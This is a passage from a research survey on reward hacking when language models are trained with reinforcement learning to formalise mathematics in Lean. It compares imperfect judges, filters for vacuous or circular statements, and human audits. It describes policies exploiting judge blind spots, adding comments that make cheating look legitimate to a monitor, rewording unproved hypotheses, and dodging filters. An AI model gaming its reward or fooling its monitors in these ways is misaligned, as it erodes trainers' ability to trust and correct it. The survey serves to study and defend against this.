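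For a formaliser with a conjunctive reward, the selected cases would be the problems where the old statement earned 0 and the new one earned 1. Experts would find the share of these new statements that are unfaithful and compare it with the share among statements the judge approved before training. The share among all outputs would be a poor baseline, because every selected statement has passed the judge and should be better than average. If the share among new approvals is clearly higher than the share before training, the policy has shifted towards errors that the judge misses.

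Gupta and Joshi report a case from medicine in which judge errors turned into reward hacking during training. A weak judge scored a policy's answers against lists of criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65% over the training run. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

### Predicting which loopholes training will find

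A judge can have many weaknesses that a particular policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin predict which weakness a policy will exploit first from two measurements made before training: how often the starting policy produces a given pattern, and how often the judge accepts it. The product of these two rates, which they call exposure, is the rate at which the pattern collects undeserved rewards at the start of training. An error is therefore harmless if the policy never produces it or the judge always catches it.

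They tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a policy of 1.5 billion parameters and judges that compare its answer with the correct one. They studied 14 known patterns of response meant to win the judge's approval without solving the problem. The policy produced these by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so the researchers mixed them into its supervised training data at three different rates. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps, with 256 responses per step and no KL penalty. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of the policy's test answers was at least 5 percentage points higher than before in two consecutive tests. This share included only wrong answers that the judge accepted.

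The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to spread. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only 6, and the one that the policy produced most often was first in only 2. A pattern with twice the exposure took about half as many steps to spread. No pattern spread in these runs if it started with fewer than about two undeserved rewards per step. In three control runs without the added examples, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

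Choosing a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test is risky, as a comparison of two related judges shows. One was 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. When trained on hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

All the exploitation took place on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. There was none on problems that it had solved in five to seven. The average advantage explains why. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate *a* and accepts the policy's responses at an overall rate *q*, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

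$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. An exploit that they accept half the time would have an average advantage of 0.71 on the hard problems and −0.29 on the easy ones. On easy problems, honest attempts receive more reward than the exploit, so training suppresses the exploit.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once that pattern fills most of the groups, it raises the average reward, so another pattern can gain only if the judge accepts it even more often. In several runs, such a pattern later took over. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and exposure correctly predicted the new dominant pattern in three of them. Blocking the original dominant pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before the policy found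 another.

None of these experiments used Lean, and a compile check would block most of the patterns because they are not formal statements. But formalisers may start with much higher exposure, because they already write unfaithful statements. In Guo and colleagues' expert review of combinatorics problems, an estimated 16 or more of ATF-32B's 100 outputs compiled, had the wrong meaning and passed both judges. At that rate, a training step with 256 candidates would give about 40 undeserved rewards, compared with the two or so that were enough to start exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs. However, those 16 statements probably had many different faults, and a policy can only amplify a fault that it can repeat. A dropped condition takes a different form in each problem, so it may be harder to reinforce than a circular hypothesis, which takes the same form in every problem.

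## Ways of making the reward harder to exploit

A trainer can use programs to catch known faults, make the judge harder to exploit, or limit how far the policy moves while it trains against an imperfect judge. Most of these defences lose some faithful statements, because a check strict enough to stop an exploit usually rejects some good translations too.

### Mechanical filters

A mechanical filter is a program that sets the reward to 0 if a statement has a particular fault. Another measure, which takes almost no compute, is to delete comments before the judge reads the statement, as Huang and colleagues did in FormaRL. Replacing the theorem's name with a neutral one takes just as little. An experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), described in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gives a reason to delete comments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter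 model on programming problems and penalised it when a judge detected cheating. The model learned to add explanations that made its cheating look legitimate.

Another filter rejects trivial conclusions. *Lean-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) searches translations of algebra exercises for eleven suspicious patterns, such as a conclusion or hypothesis that is just `True`. A policy can easily evade such a list, for example by writing the conclusion `1 = 1`, which is as empty as `True`. A stronger filter runs Lean's automatic proof commands on the statement and rejects it if any of them succeeds. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses six commands, five with a limit of 10 seconds and one with a limit of 30, so checking a statement can take up to 80 seconds. Checking the 1,024 candidates in one StepFun-Formalizer step this way could take up to 23 hours of processor time.

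This version of the filter also rejects faithful statements of easy theorems and some harder ones. For example, the command `norm_num`, which is meant for numerical calculation, has a shortcut that proves the square root of 2 is irrational. The result also depends on wording. According to *Beyond Correctness*, a command may prove one translation of a theorem within seconds but take ten times the time limit on another. The filter is therefore safest on hard problems, where an instant proof is suspicious.

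A program can check for contradictory hypotheses by replacing the conclusion with `False` and running a prover on the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a statement from the CombiBench test set that would fail this check. The problem is about an infinite periodic word and its smallest period. The Lean version implied that 0 is not a period, but every word matches itself after a shift of 0, so a model could derive `False` and then prove anything. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

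Testing for contradictory hypotheses requires no proof search if a full proof already exists. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) replace the theorem's conclusion with an opaque proposition about which Lean has no information. If the original proof still compiles, it did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. They added the test after a judge approved a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals even though its hypotheses were contradictory.

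A proof of `False` from the hypotheses shows that they are inconsistent, but a failed search for such a proof does not show that they are consistent. The filter also needs an exception for impossibility theorems. A faithful version of "no integers satisfy these equations" may list the equations as hypotheses and conclude `False`, and that theorem is true only if its hypotheses are contradictory.

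The remaining filter checks for circular statements by trying to prove the conclusion from one hypothesis at a time. It must use only weak proof commands, because a strong prover would cause it to reject faithful statements such as "If *n* is even, then *n*² is even", whose conclusion follows from its single hypothesis.

### One statement that fails and one that passes

The circular theorem about an arithmetic sequence from the previous section shows how the filters work together. Its hypothesis `hu` is the same as its conclusion and conflicts with `hsum`, the hypothesis about the sums. Suppose the policy adds a comment that repeats the original problem.

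1. The program deletes the comment, so the judge sees only the Lean code.
2. The conclusion passes the pattern search, because it is a real claim about the sequence.
3. The program replaces the conclusion with `False`. A proof exists, but the prover has to think of applying `hsum` at 0, 1 and 2 and comparing the results with `hu`. A quick search could miss this.
4. The program tries each hypothesis alone, and `hu` proves the conclusion in one step:

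```lean
example (u : ℕ → ℝ) (hu : ∃ c, ∀ k, u (k + 1) = u k + c) :
    ∃ c, ∀ k, u (k + 1) = u k + c := by exact hu
```

The reward is therefore 0. But a policy could avoid this check by instead assuming that *u*(*k* + 2) − *u*(*k* + 1) = *u*(*k* + 1) − *u*(*k*) for every *k*. This assumption is equivalent to `hu`, but deriving the conclusion from it takes a short induction, so `exact` fails. If the policy also corrected the indexing in `hsum`, the contradiction would disappear, and the statement would pass every filter.

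Models repackage assumptions in this way. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes an automated project in which the conclusion of nearly every lemma came from an unproved hypothesis. Over about 150 cycles, the system kept renaming and rewording that hypothesis without proving it.

Some unfaithful statements pass the filters without any trick to hide the error. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a ProofNet exercise from a linear algebra textbook. The book uses **F** for either the real or the complex numbers, but the Lean version covers only complex vector spaces. Its hypotheses are consistent and its conclusion is a genuine claim, so the filters accept it. A program can't detect that the real case is missing without the book, and ProofNet's editors missed the error too.

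### What stricter checking costs

Mei and Douglas measured the effect of combining checks. Their full set consists of GPT-5.5 as a direct judge, a back-translation check, the test for vacuous statements and a numerical test. The numerical test evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points, which can expose a wrong sign but usually not a domain that is too narrow. A statement must pass every check that applies to it. The table shows the percentages of incorrect statements accepted and correct statements rejected, calculated from their counts.

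| Statements | GPT-5.5 alone: incorrect accepted / correct rejected | All checks: incorrect accepted / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 9.7% / 17.6% | 1.7% / 45.1% |
| *Beyond Compilation* textbook problems | 9.4% / 11.4% | 2.8% / 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 12.7% / 8.0% | 6.9% / 14.7% |

The full set of checks let through far fewer errors, though the figures don't show how much of this came from the mechanical tests and how much from the extra language-model check. On special functions, it also rejected nearly half of the correct statements. Mei and Douglas chose this strictness because they are building a library and can send rejected statements to a person.

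In reinforcement learning, these rejections of correct statements would also make it easier for faulty statements to displace faithful ones. With GPT-5.5 alone, 82% of correct special-function statements are accepted, so statements with a given fault would have to be accepted more often than that. With all the checks, the threshold drops to 55%, although the extra checks also make that rate harder for faulty statements to reach.

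### Evidence from program specifications

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used filters and tests in reinforcement learning on a task with a similar weakness. Its models write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier checks that the program meets the specification, but every program meets `ensures true`, which places no constraints on the program.

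Their reward is the sum of four parts: 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for passing the verifier, and up to 0.50 for ruling out wrong behaviour. Without a filter, the trivial specification `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious specification that compiles but fails verification would earn 0.20. The researchers therefore give 0 to trivial specifications. They also give 0 if the model changes the program or inserts unproved assumptions.

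To measure what a specification rules out, the reward calculation runs the program on chosen inputs and replaces each output with wrong ones. For example, a program that returns the largest element of a list gives 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and −1 for an empty list. The wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the first list and 99 for the empty list. A specification that says only that the result for a non-empty list is at least as large as every element rejects the 3 and accepts the rest, so it earns a quarter of the 0.50 available for rejecting wrong outputs. Adding that the result must come from the list raises this to three quarters.

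After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs, up from 18.2%, on programs from a different source than the training set. The model's verification rate nearly doubled, to 10.4%. With a similar reward that replaced the tests with a comparison against a reference, the rejection rate was 17.6%.

Experiments that removed parts of the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed that the reward needed both verification and tests. Without the tests, the rejection rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without verification, it rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning. No experiment removed the rule against trivial specifications, so its separate effect is unknown.

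The 58,256 tests cost only about $250, but scoring took almost half of each training step. The method is harder to apply to theorems because, unlike programs, they can't be run to find the right output. A trainer could still test some definitions and hypotheses on known examples, for instance by checking that the hypotheses of a theorem about finite groups hold for a specific finite group.

### Splitting the judgement into criteria

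Instead of asking for one verdict, a trainer can ask separate questions about a statement. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, use four criteria:

- **Grounding:** every symbol stands for a concept in the source or the library.
- **Statement:** each formal statement says what the corresponding sentence says.
- **Coverage:** every claim in the source appears in the formal version.
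- **Inference:** the conclusion follows from the stated premises and steps.

A language model judges each criterion, and further checks cover syntax errors, type errors and other errors that the proof assistant reports. If a check fails, a model revises the part at fault. This repeats until a version passes every check, up to a limit of five revisions.

The researchers analyse what happens when such a loop gets an additional, imperfect check. Let *w* be the share of problems for which the old loop returns a statement that passes but is wrong, and *c* the share for which it returns one that passes and is correct. On those returned statements, the new check rejects a share *f* of the correct ones and misses a share *m* of the wrong ones. If both loops see the same sequence of candidates, the new share of wrong results *w*′ satisfies

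$$m\,w \;\le\; w' \;\le\; w + c\,f.$$

The lower bound holds because the new loop still returns every wrong statement that the new check misses. The upper bound allows for the new check rejecting a correct statement that the old loop returned, after which the loop may accept a wrong one. With *w* = 10%, *c* = 70%, *f* = 20% and *m* = 50%, the new share lies between 5% and 24%, so a check that catches half of the wrong statements could still more than double their share. The share can't rise if the check never rejects a correct statement.

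Refinement can damage a correct first draft only if a check wrongly rejects it, because the loop immediately returns any draft that passes every check. The damage persists if no check covers the changed meaning, if the judges responsible for checking it miss the change, or if the loop gives more weight to progress with the proof assistant than to the judges' warnings.

Xu and colleagues tested this on ProofNet and miniF2F in Lean, and on two sets of everyday and logical reasoning problems in another proof assistant. Without the statement check, the share of ProofNet problems with a passing but wrong result rose from 9.0% to 15.2%. Removing the coverage or grounding check changed that share by less than one percentage point. The coverage judge also missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the statement judge missed, so it added little protection.

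In a human-annotated sample, the checks rejected a correct first draft for 16% of ProofNet problems, but refinement made none of these drafts wrong. On e-SNLI, the everyday-reasoning set, they rejected a correct first draft for 24% of problems, and refinement turned correct drafts into wrong ones for 8%. In a separate analysis, all the new statement-level faults in accepted revisions came from attempts to fix types, syntax or inference. This fits the earlier finding that repairing Lean errors can change a statement's meaning.

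The study covers refinement at inference with fixed models and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. Its bounds do not carry over directly, because a policy in training changes its candidates in response to the checks. Within a single batch, adding a required check can only reduce the number of wrong statements that earn the reward. It would do harm in later batches if its false rejections had trained the policy to avoid faithful forms.

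Asking the judge separate questions can also point it to faults that a comparison tends to miss. The rater in Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues' *SAGE* (2026) checks for missing, wrong and extra components, then assesses the statement as a whole. The check for extra components is meant to catch faults such as circular hypotheses.

The system revises a draft until it compiles and the rater approves it. For 73.3% of competition problems without supplied solutions, at least one of its four attempts passed a separate evaluation, compared with 42.0% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2. The system also drafts in several stages, so the rater does not account for the whole difference. Like Xu and colleagues, Hirtz and colleagues did not use their criteria as a training reward.

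### Finer diagnosis

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that also names the type of error, locates it and writes a corrected statement. It distinguishes 28 types, including an altered quantifier, a missing range for a variable, and subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean gives 3 − 5 = 0. A trainer could use this diagnosis to penalize a changed conclusion more than a minor slip, but the researchers mention using the judge to train policies only as a possibility.

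The judge's results also depend on where the errors come from. It caught 84% of unfaithful test statements when the errors were planted by the same method as in its training data, but 65% on ConsistencyCheck, where people made the errors. The Qwen3-8B model it was trained from caught 64% on ConsistencyCheck.

Newer general models also struggle to find every defect in a faulty statement. Feng and colleagues asked eight models to link phrases in the original to parts of the Lean code and mark each mismatch. GPT-6 Astra, the best at locating defects, found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty statements. This weakness matters more for rewards that give partial credit, because a yes-or-no reward needs only one correctly identified defect to reject a statement.

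The judge also needs the relevant context, such as the meaning of **F** in the linear algebra example. When Feng and colleagues withheld the context and assumptions, the best model recognised only 28.2% of the statements whose faithfulness it could no longer determine. Without the context, a judge will therefore often give a reward of 0 or 1 that is only a guess.

### Requiring several judges to agree

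A second judge helps if it rejects statements that the first one wrongly accepts. Suppose two judges each accept 80% of faithful statements and 10% of unfaithful ones. If a judge accepts a kind of statement at rate *a* and the correlation between the two judges' verdicts on it is ρ, both accept it at rate

$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a).$$

The table assumes that 20% of the candidates are faithful.

| Reward requires | Faithful accepted | Unfaithful accepted | Approvals that are correct |
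|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Two judges, independent errors (ρ = 0) | 64% | 1% | 94% |
| Two judges, correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) | 72% | 5.5% | 77% |
| Two judges that always agree (ρ = 1) | 80% | 10% | 67% |

If the two judges' errors are independent, the second judge removes nine-tenths of the false acceptances but also a fifth of the correct approvals. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it removes fewer than half of the false acceptances. The two judges that Guo and colleagues combined were close to this correlated case, since their published rates imply a correlation of about 0.6 on altered statements and 0.5 on correct ones. If 20% of candidates were faithful, adding the second judge to QwQ-32B would raise the share of approvals that are correct only from 67% to 72%.

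Averages also hide faults that both judges usually miss, which matter most for reward hacking. If both judges miss the same fault 95% of the time, requiring them to agree barely lowers the reward for statements with that fault, while the additional false rejections lower the reward for faithful statements.

Choosing judges from different developers may not solve this. When Wong and colleagues trained a policy against only one judge, three judges from other developers also became much worse at detecting its cheating. Detection declined less for more capable judges, even though all the judges had performed similarly before training. A trainer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from one stronger judge than from two weaker ones. The experiment involved programming, so the comparison still needs testing on formal statements.

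### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, works against any exploit without identifying it. It also works against improvement. If a candidate *y* has an average reward *R*(*y*), the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty gives it a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

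where π_ref is the starting policy and β is the weight of the penalty. The table shows the best balance for the previous section's invented example, in which 10% of the candidates were faithful at the start and 1% had a fault that the judge nearly always missed.

| β | Faithful | Fault the judge misses | Ordinary faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 80% |

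With a KL penalty weight of 0.04, the value used for Mathesis, the fault that the judge misses still comes to dominate the policy's outputs in this example. A weight of 1 suppresses the fault but also prevents most of the improvement. The best weight in between depends on the judge's errors, which the trainer doesn't know in advance. These numbers are only a guide, because GRPO rescales rewards and training normally stops before the reward and the penalty balance. Wong and colleagues used a KL penalty, and their policy still learned to exploit the reward.

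Changing how GRPO scales advantages can also reduce the effect of judge errors. Jana and colleagues do not divide by the group's standard deviation when training AIPROVER, because this would amplify noise in groups whose rewards barely differ. If the judge wrongly approves one statement in a group of eight and rejects the rest, that statement's advantage is then 0.875 instead of 2.65. The advantage of a rare correct statement shrinks by the same amount, so learning on hard problems may slow down.

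Early stopping can preserve a policy from before an exploit becomes common. In the invented example, the share of faithful statements peaked and then fell while the average reward kept rising, so the reward could not have shown when to stop. Huang, Zhang and colleagues chose the version of their model with the highest reward on separate validation programs. Jana and colleagues undo a round of training if the reward on held-out problems does not improve. These rules guard against memorising the training problems, but they would not catch an exploit that also works on new problems. Detecting that requires a measure the policy is not trained on, such as expert review of a sample of statements from each saved version.

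### Updating the judge

The trainer can also use the policy's own outputs to improve the judge. Experts review recent statements that earned the reward, and the trainer adds the incorrect ones to the judge's training data or writes a filter to catch similar errors.

Wong and colleagues tried a version of this with a detector that reads the policy's internal activations. They trained it on outputs from three earlier runs, and when they repeated those runs with the detector in place, no cheating took hold. The detector also suppressed cheating in new runs, but in those runs the policy's activations shifted in ways that made it less sensitive. Lyu and colleagues had less success with a rule against one exploit, because the policy soon found another. A single update may therefore not be enough, especially if the policy already produces other faults that the judge accepts.

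Updating the judge repeatedly requires a steady supply of expert labels. If 5% of the judge's approvals are mistaken, experts have to read about 400 approved statements to find 20 mistakes. They also need to label faithful statements that the judge rejected, because a judge retrained only on its false acceptances may become too strict. Each update also changes the reward, so the trainer has to rescore earlier outputs with the new judge before comparing them with later ones.

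## Testing whether a higher reward means more faithful statements

The training judge's score can rise because the policy writes more faithful statements or because it writes more of the errors that the judge misses. Distinguishing the two requires evidence that was not used in the reward, which can come from a different judge, a proof of equivalence to a reference statement, or reviewers who don't know which model wrote each statement. The most direct test is to have people label outputs from before and after training, then compare the judge's errors on the two sets.

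### How selection inflates a judge's score

Selecting statements that a judge approves can raise the judge's score without any training. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) used two formalisers to translate the miniF2F test problems and compared an automated judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers. The judge translates the Lean back into prose, then uses a language model to check whether the result matches the original. This judge comes from the project that published Herald's accuracy of 97%.

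| Formaliser | One attempt: judge / people | Up to 128 attempts: judge / people |
|---|---|---|
| Herald | 49.6% / 55.3% | 97.5% / 62.7% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 58.6% / 88.1% | 98.4% / 90.6% |

The judge was probably the same in both tests. If so, it was too strict with one attempt and too lenient with 128. Kimina's score rose by 40 points under the judge and by 2.5 points under human review. Much of the 40-point rise came from faithful statements that the judge had rejected the first time. For Herald, however, the reviewers found no faithful translation for at least a third of the problems that the judge passed with 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning also selects for statements that the judge approves, so the training judge's score can rise a lot while faithfulness rises only a little.

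### Other judges and formal equivalence

Adding a second judge is the easiest check, but even a judge from another developer can share the first one's errors. Zhang and colleagues accept a statement only if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade it at least 9 out of 10. Gemini rejected only 17 of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted, but the researchers caution that this agreement is not independent confirmation.

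They therefore compared the rule with the judgments of three human reviewers, who did not see the judges' grades. The reviewers assessed 59 outputs from Aristotle, a formal reasoning system by the company Harmonic. The rule agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 outputs, while LeanScorer, the judge that rates conditions separately, agreed on 45.

The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 outputs that the rule accepted, a precision of 96%. Precision was this high mostly because Aristotle was seldom wrong. Only six of its compiling outputs were unfaithful, and the rule accepted two of them, a false-acceptance rate of 33%. On outputs from the researchers' own agent, which made more mistakes, precision was also 96%, but a similar calculation gives a false-acceptance rate of only about 9%. A test of reward hacking should therefore report how many unfaithful statements the judge was given, as well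 as how many of its approvals were right.

Human labels also have limits, since each pair of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the cases. In one disputed output, the model stated that a map between groups is injective, using a Mathlib object whose type already guarantees that the map is a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected it and one accepted it, because they disagreed about whether a property guaranteed by the type counts as stated.

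Formal equivalence to a reference avoids such judgements but misses many faithful statements. It can still be good enough for ranking models. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, Poiroux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the BEq+ score and human-rated accuracy, compared with 0.66 for the compile rate. But none of those models had been trained on BEq, and the correlation may not hold for models that have. StepFun-Formalizer, which was trained on BEq, led Kimina-Autoformalizer on ProverBench, but the lead disappeared when experts judged the outputs.

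If a test set has no references, a trainer can create some by having people confirm a few outputs. Zhang and colleagues used 40 confirmed statements as references and compared them with 183 other accepted outputs for the same problems. BEq certified 113 pairs as equivalent. It certified only about half of the pairs in which the two statements encoded the problem differently, so a failed comparison is weak evidence that a statement is wrong.

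### FormaRL's human audit

To check their method by hand, Huang and colleagues selected 100 statements from RAutoformalizer and 100 from Qwen2.5-Coder after training with FormaRL. The table shows the share of compiling statements that people accepted and the share that the evaluation judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted.

| Model | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 points |
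| Qwen2.5-Coder with FormaRL | 38.8% | 50.4% | 11.6 points |

The judge overrated both models by about the same amount, and the researchers conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking. In the audit, people accepted more than a third of the trained model's compiling statements, which rules out a gross failure, such as the collapse into `False`, but not a moderate one.

One reason is the sample size. The judge's percentages probably describe about 650 statements per model, because they equal the ratios of accepted to compiling statements in the main test on uproof with 16 attempts. People read only about 100, so the human figures are less certain. The number they read must have differed slightly from 100, because exactly 100 statements can't give a share of 38.8%. On these assumptions, a 95% confidence interval for the change in the difference runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise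 of 13. The interval for the trained model's 13.8-point lead in human acceptance runs from about 1 to 27 points.

A stable difference is also the wrong thing to look for. If a share *p* of the compiling statements is faithful, and the judge has recall *r* and false-acceptance rate *a*, its excess approval is

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,(1-r).$$

The first term counts false acceptances and the second counts faithful statements that the judge rejects. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the excess shrinks as *p* rises. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 78.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on ProofNet. With that recall, the baseline figures imply a false-acceptance rate of about 24%. At that rate, the trained model's excess should have been about 6 points, but it was 11.6, which implies a false-acceptance rate of about 33%.

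This is weak evidence that the trained model's errors were harder for the judge to spot. The interval for the difference between the two rates runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 21. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 24% to 33%, reviewers would need to label about 390 unfaithful statements from each model.

RAutoformalizer had a different training history from the FormaRL-trained model, so a difference between the two need not come from reinforcement learning, however many statements are labeled. The natural baseline is Qwen2.5-Coder before FormaRL training. Only 3.7% of its statements compiled on uproof, so collecting 100 that compile would take about 2,700 attempts, but this requires little compute for a model of its size.

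The audit also does not test the judge that supplied the reward. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for most of the training, but the table compares people with Qwen2.5-7B. If the policy had learned to produce errors that only DeepSeek-V3 misses, the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's approval rate and the human rate would not reveal it, though the human rate would be lower than it could have been.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to factual questions, has a better design for this purpose. People labelled 100 answers at each of two stages, and none of the six judges accepted a wrong answer at either stage. But if 50 of the 100 answers were wrong, a false-acceptance rate of up to about 6% would be compatible with that result. The task is also easier to judge, because each question has a known answer.

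### Changing FormaRL's judges

Huang and colleagues trained one policy with Qwen2.5-7B as its judge. This policy had an advantage in testing because Qwen2.5-7B was also the default evaluator. The table compares its results on uproof with those of the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.

| Attempts | DeepSeek-V3 in training: compiles / accepted | Qwen2.5-7B in training: compiles / accepted |
|---|---|---|
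| 1 | 18.6% / 9.6% | 28.5% / 11.7% |
| 8 | 62.2% / 29.8% | 69.8% / 27.6% |
| 16 | 66.7% / 33.6% | 79.8% / 31.3% |

The policy trained with the Qwen evaluator did better than the other policy with one attempt but worse with 8 or 16. The order reversed because the judge reads only the first candidate that compiles, so extra attempts mainly make up for failures to compile. With one attempt, the Qwen-trained policy benefited from compiling 1.5 times as often as the other. With 16, its advantage in compiling was proportionally smaller, and the share of compiling statements that the judge accepted mattered more. That share was 39% for the Qwen-trained policy and 50% for the other.

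Qwen2.5-7B accepted a smaller share of the compiling statements from the Qwen-trained policy than from the other policy. The share should have been larger if the Qwen-trained policy had become good at exploiting that judge's errors, so the result suggests that the weaker judge mainly let through more ordinary errors. But the Qwen-trained policy also produced compiling statements for more problems, probably including harder ones, so the comparison does not rule out some exploitation. With 1,000 test problems and apparently one training run per judge, differences of about 2 points could also be due to chance.

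An appendix to the paper rescores another trained model, based on DeepSeek-Math-7B, with three evaluators. The table gives the share of single attempts that compiled and passed.

| Evaluator | ProofNet: RAutoformalizer / FormaRL | uproof: RAutoformalizer / FormaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7% / 31.8% | 6.2% / 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% / 27.5% | 4.7% / 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5% / 26.7% | 5.1% / 5.4% |

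Huang and colleagues take these results as evidence against reward hacking. The trained model leads in every comparison, and its lead is smallest under DeepSeek-V3, the default training judge, whereas overfitting to that judge would produce the opposite pattern. But the large leads are on ProofNet, whose problems were in the training set. On uproof, the lead falls from 2.4 points under the weakest evaluator to 1.1 under GPT-4o and 0.3 under DeepSeek-V3, or about three problems in 1,000. For this model, the measured gain on new problems with one attempt depends almost entirely on the judge.

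### ReForm under two judges and human review

The evidence is stronger for ReForm, which was trained to criticise and revise its own drafts. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B by an average of 14.8 points on four benchmarks when Qwen3-235B-A22B judged the statements, and by 18.0 points when CriticLean-14B did. Chen and colleagues describe CriticLean as an independent judge, but both judges had supplied rewards during ReForm's training.

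ReForm's lead was larger under CriticLean than under Qwen because of AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. ReForm led on that benchmark by 6 problems under Qwen and 10 under CriticLean. Its average lead on the other three benchmarks was 13.1 points under Qwen and 12.9 under CriticLean. The larger overall lead is therefore weak evidence that ReForm had adapted to CriticLean. The two judges give similar estimates of how much better ReForm is, although both may miss the same errors.

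Chen and colleagues also argue that the gains are too large to be noise from the judge. They calculate that the 14.4-point lead on PutnamBench is 2.5 standard deviations and the 20-point lead on AIME 2025 is 3.5. Both figures imply a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, although PutnamBench has 644 problems and AIME 2025 has only 30. Sampling error alone gives about 2.8 points for PutnamBench and 12 for AIME 2025, so the PutnamBench lead is less likely to be due to chance. Neither calculation covers systematic errors, such as a fault the judge nearly always misses, which would not average out over more problems.

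The human review bears on this directly. Researchers with experience in Lean assessed ReForm-8B's final statements for two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | People | Qwen3-235B-A22B | CriticLean-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 86.1% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| ProofNet | 69.4% | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Qwen's scores are close to the human ones, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so there is no sign that it consistently overrated ReForm. CriticLean, the judge behind the task reward, matched the human score on ProofNet but exceeded it by 6 points on miniF2F, or about 15 problems. It is unknown whether this gap grew during training, because nobody reviewed the model's earlier outputs. Similar totals can also hide errors in individual verdicts. On the ConsistencyCheck test, Qwen disagreed with the experts on about one statement in six.

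The review supports ReForm's accuracy better than its improvement over the Goedel formaliser, which the review did not cover. Still, ReForm's lead on ProofNet would disappear only if people accepted about 69% of the Goedel model's statements. Qwen accepted 47%, so its error on the Goedel model would have to be much larger than its error on ReForm.

The evidence for reinforcement learning itself is weaker. It added only about six problems under Qwen on each of the two benchmarks with a human review, and its clearest gain was on PutnamBench, which the review did not cover.

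### Errors in the human-written statements

Test sets also contain mistakes. While building ConsistencyCheck, Chen and colleagues' annotators found semantic errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written formal statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. The exact rates are uncertain because together they imply that about 26% of the 859 statements are unfaithful, whereas the precision and recall the paper reports for its judges imply about 38% in most cases.

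Other audits give different figures, such as Poiroux and colleagues' 31.8% for ProofNet, partly because reviewers apply different standards. Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of miniF2F's problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. They counted simplifications as discrepancies, such as a theorem that covers only non-negative numbers when the problem concerns all real numbers. They also found 16 statements that were unprovable because of faults like a missing bracket.

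These errors in the references affect tests that compare the output with a reference, but not judges or human reviewers who compare it with the original text. Poiroux and colleagues note that earlier human evaluations on ProofNet therefore remain valid after their corrections, which changed only the Lean code.

Faults in the ordinary-language text affect every method. Some miniF2F problems omit a condition or give a wrong answer, and a faithful translation reproduces the fault. Ospanov and colleagues measured how much such faults can affect results by running Kimina-Autoformalizer with a prover, Goedel-V2-7B. The pair proved 49.2% of the problems in the original test set in a form that matched the original competition problem. The same models reached 69.7% on a corrected version whose ordinary-language and formal statements were simplified to the same degree. This difference of 20.5 percentage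 points is larger than ReForm's average lead over its baseline.

Provers can help find such errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* cites a project on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which AI systems exposed an error in a formal statement that required *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0.

### Changing one number in the problem

A trainer can also test faithfulness by making a small change to the text and checking whether the Lean changes with it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, June 2026) applies this test to miniF2F and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The seven models it evaluates translate a theorem together with its proof.

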